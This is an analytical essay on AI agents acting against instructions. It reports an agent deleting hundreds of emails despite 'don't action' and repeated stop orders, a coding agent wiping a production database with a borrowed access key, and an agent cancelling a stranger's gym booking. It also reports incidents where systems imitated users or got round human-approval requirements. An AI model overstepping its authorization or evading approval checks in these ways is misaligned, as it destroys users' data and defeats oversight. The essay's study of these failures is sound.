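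The model's later statement about its conduct needs a separate test. Researchers could change the same internal signal while the model is acting, keep the visible record identical, and then ask the model about its conduct. If its answer changed, the answer would depend partly on what had happened inside the model when it acted. If only changes to the visible record affected the answer, the model would be judging its conduct from that record, as an outsider would. It might still have understood the instruction when it acted, but its statement would not be evidence of that.

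## Failures reported from systems in use

In an experiment, researchers know what text the model received and what counted as doing the task. Reports from everyday use rarely include both, and usually consist of a user's account, some screenshots and whatever the agent wrote afterwards. But the people in these cases gave the commands for their own purposes, and some had a lot to lose.

When an agent acts against its user's wishes, it may have *lost* the instruction, meaning the words were no longer in the model's input when it acted. It may have *misread* an instruction that was still there. Or it may have *overridden* the instruction, having identified what the user wanted, because something else determined what it did.

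### An inbox and a forgotten condition

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email account to an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model act on a person's computer and accounts. She told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails from that inbox. It had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026).

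Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on her keep list. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

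Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software may replace the older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and a model can't follow a condition that is no longer in its input. The reference to a keep list suggests that some of the earlier sorting work survived. If so, the agent retained the task but lost the condition attached to it.

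This explanation is plausible, but the website CoClaw says OpenClaw's documentation doesn't independently confirm it. It also doesn't explain the last three minutes, because Yue sent her orders to stop while the agent was already deleting. The software may have held her messages until the model finished its run of commands. Or the model may have received them and carried on anyway, which would be a much more serious failure. The screenshot doesn't show which happened.

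Yue's test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks in which the agent obeyed her instruction did not show whether the instruction would remain in its context during a longer job.

### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live customer data. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single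 command.

The deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the recent backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. According to the AI Incident Database, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026, and Railway later helped recover the data.

Crane doesn't quote the request he gave the agent, but he reproduces the agent's explanation, in which it quotes some of its standing rules. One of them forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent didn't violate the rule's wording, though it almost certainly violated the intent. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted the agent to ask before destroying anything important, and we would expect a competent engineer to apply it to a database without being told.

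The agent probably still had access to these rules, since it could quote them afterwards and software of this kind normally supplies standing rules throughout a session. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, it was wrong about what the volume contained, which is different from misreading the rule. Even so, it went beyond its authorization, because nobody had asked it to delete even a staging volume and Crane had created the key for managing web domains.

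Crane also blames Railway, with some justification. The company's system let a key meant for routine domain work delete customer data without confirmation. A hurried human contractor with the same key could have made the same mistake.

### A place on a waiting list

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about a man called Andrew, who asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent soon told him it had found a way to book several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked if it was possible to move him to the top.

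The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It reported that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that the cancellation had gone through. According to TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, Andrew asked the agent to reinstate that person, and it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back".

We have only a paraphrase of Andrew's request, and the exact wording of the request matters. If he asked whether a move was *possible*, he was literally asking a question, and the agent could have answered that it was possible only by removing other people. The agent called the cancellation a test, which fits this reading, since it may have been trying the move to find out whether it was possible. But people often phrase requests as questions. If Andrew was requesting the move, the agent understood the result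 he wanted and chose a means that he would probably have ruled out if he had thought of it.

On either reading, the agent broke no limit that Andrew is known to have stated. In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, says the user "didn't explicitly approve" the agent's action and that the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026). TechRadar's writer argues that people know a request to get into a class doesn't mean removing someone else, which is surely true of most people. However, Andrew had just heard about the first loophole, and TechRadar mentions no objection from him. The agent may have treated this as a sign that loopholes were acceptable, although booking early is quite different from taking a stranger's place.

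The evidence for this case is the weakest of the three. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the incident to 30 April 2026, more than three months before ABC reported it. Andrew later deleted his post about it and declined a BBC interview. The government notice relies on ABC's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Reports also differ on the size of the first loophole. ABC reported that the agent booked several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that it booked months beyond the normal limit.

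### What an agent's apology is evidence of

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent answered, "I violated every principle I was given", and listed its failings. Crane presents this as an admission that the agent had ignored its safety rules. Yue's agent also acknowledged violating her instructions and apologized, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

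The agents' confessions do not show that they understood the rules when they broke them. Like the model that METR questioned about its cheating, these agents assessed their conduct afterwards, and a model can produce a convincing confession from just the rules, a record of the deletion and a question from an unhappy user.

We can put this in terms of Bayes' rule, with invented numbers. Suppose that an agent which recognized the rule before acting would later write such a confession 95% of the time, and an agent which didn't would write one 90% of the time. If we started out thinking the two equally likely, the confession should raise the probability that the agent had recognized the rule only to

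0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

A note written *before* the deletion would be much stronger evidence that the agent recognized the rule. If an agent that recognized the rule would mention it beforehand 40% of the time, and one that didn't would mention it only 2% of the time, the note would raise the probability of recognition to 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95. Even then, the agent's written reasoning might not show what determined its action.

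The PocketOS confession is especially poor evidence of understanding because the agent partly denies having understood. It listed "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" among its failings and said it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. Both statements suggest ignorance more than defiance, but they are no more reliable than the rest of the confession. The agent applied the rule about git commands to the database only after it knew the result. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot's own report.

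If compaction did remove Yue's instruction, her agent apologized for breaking a rule that wasn't in its input when it started deleting. It could apologize because the rule, or her complaint about it, was available by then.

These explanations still have some value. The PocketOS agent's answer is fairly good evidence that the rules were in its input and that the model could apply them in hindsight. It also gives an investigator something to check, such as whether the agent mentioned staging before it sent the command. An investigator could also give the same record to a model that hadn't taken part and ask it, as Crane did, why it had deleted the data. If it wrote much the same confession, we would have little reason to think the original depended on memory of what had led to the deletion.

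### Everyday corrections

Dramatic incidents are weak evidence of how often instructions go wrong in ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It collects almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages, in which software developers worked with coding agents. The developers chose to install a tool that logged their sessions on public projects, so they may not be typical.

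These users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Yet a language model rating each session's success from 0 to 100 scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher. Both results can hold because a user can correct a bad first attempt and still finish with something useful.

Users may push back because the agent understood the request but wrote code that doesn't work, or because they changed their minds, so the pushback figure isn't a rate of misunderstanding. The success ratings are probably somewhat too high because the collection may miss sessions that people abandoned. The average rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 51.2 if abandoned sessions made up 30% of the total and each scored zero.

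Liu and colleagues, who built the TiGanEval test, examined 100 of these sessions, chosen at random. Human annotators judged that the user's first instruction left out something that later proved necessary in 56% of them. Given the sample size, the true share in the collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

The annotators then examined the later messages in those sessions that added or changed a requirement. They judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of these requirements before the user stated them. Liu and colleagues write in their summary that it could have done so from the project itself, but the annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the session, including errors in the agent's own work. The share that an agent could have inferred before starting may therefore be lower. The annotators also knew how each session had turned out, which can make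 a requirement look more obvious than it was.

An incomplete first instruction isn't necessarily a mistake by the user. The sampled sessions had about 17 user messages on average, and many people work out what they want by looking at a first attempt. This is reasonable when the user can discard a bad attempt, but much riskier when the agent can delete emails or cancel someone else's booking.

### Counting incidents

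The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of more serious failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organization, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's findings of 28 August, lists 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026.

The Observatory counts an incident when there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, which relays a report from The Guardian. In some cases, systems imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act, and in others they got round rules that required a person's approval. These categories are much narrower than misunderstanding an instruction.

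The Observatory finds its cases in posts on the social network X. Most of this year's came from software developers, as Eastern Eye reports. We can write the number of incidents it records as

C = N × f × r

where N is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, f is the share in which a relevant failure occurs, and r is the share of those failures that someone notices, posts on X and the Observatory picks up. The Observatory knows C, but calculating the failure rate f would also require N and r, and nobody has published either.

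The same problem affects comparisons between months. The count in July was 1.94 times the count in June. If people gave agents 25% more tasks and were 55% more likely to post about a failure, the count would grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.55, or about 1.94, without any change in the failure rate. People had a reason to pay more attention in July, when, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, OpenAI said its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

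June was also unusually low, so comparing July only with June exaggerates the rise. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the other five months averaged 240 incidents each. If it includes August, the average outside June and July is about 200. July's count was high in either case.

The Observatory says its figures probably underestimate the number of incidents, since many people never post about them. That seems likely, although some posts may also be exaggerated or mistaken. The reports are most useful for showing that certain kinds of failure happen outside laboratories and for suggesting what researchers should test.

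### How people compare

People misunderstand instructions and exceed their authority too, but none of these collections measures how often they do so in the same work. A developer who gives an incomplete first instruction to an agent might give an equally incomplete one to a colleague. To compare people with agents, researchers could give human programmers the same first messages and projects, then count how many of the later requirements they met or asked about.

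Baumann and colleagues do compare agents with people on security, a requirement that users often leave unstated. In sessions where an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept, the code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote. This suggests that agents working largely alone may write less secure code than people do. But the developers chose which work to hand over, and may have checked the agent's code less carefully. Baumann and colleagues also detected the vulnerabilities with a program that scans code for known problems, which can raise false alarms. And an agent may write insecure code because it lacks the skill, even if it understands that the user wants secure code.

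The three incidents also left less time for correction than many human mistakes do. A human assistant who started deleting Yue's emails one at a time would probably have stopped when she first objected. Crane had no chance to object, because the agent deleted his database in nine seconds.
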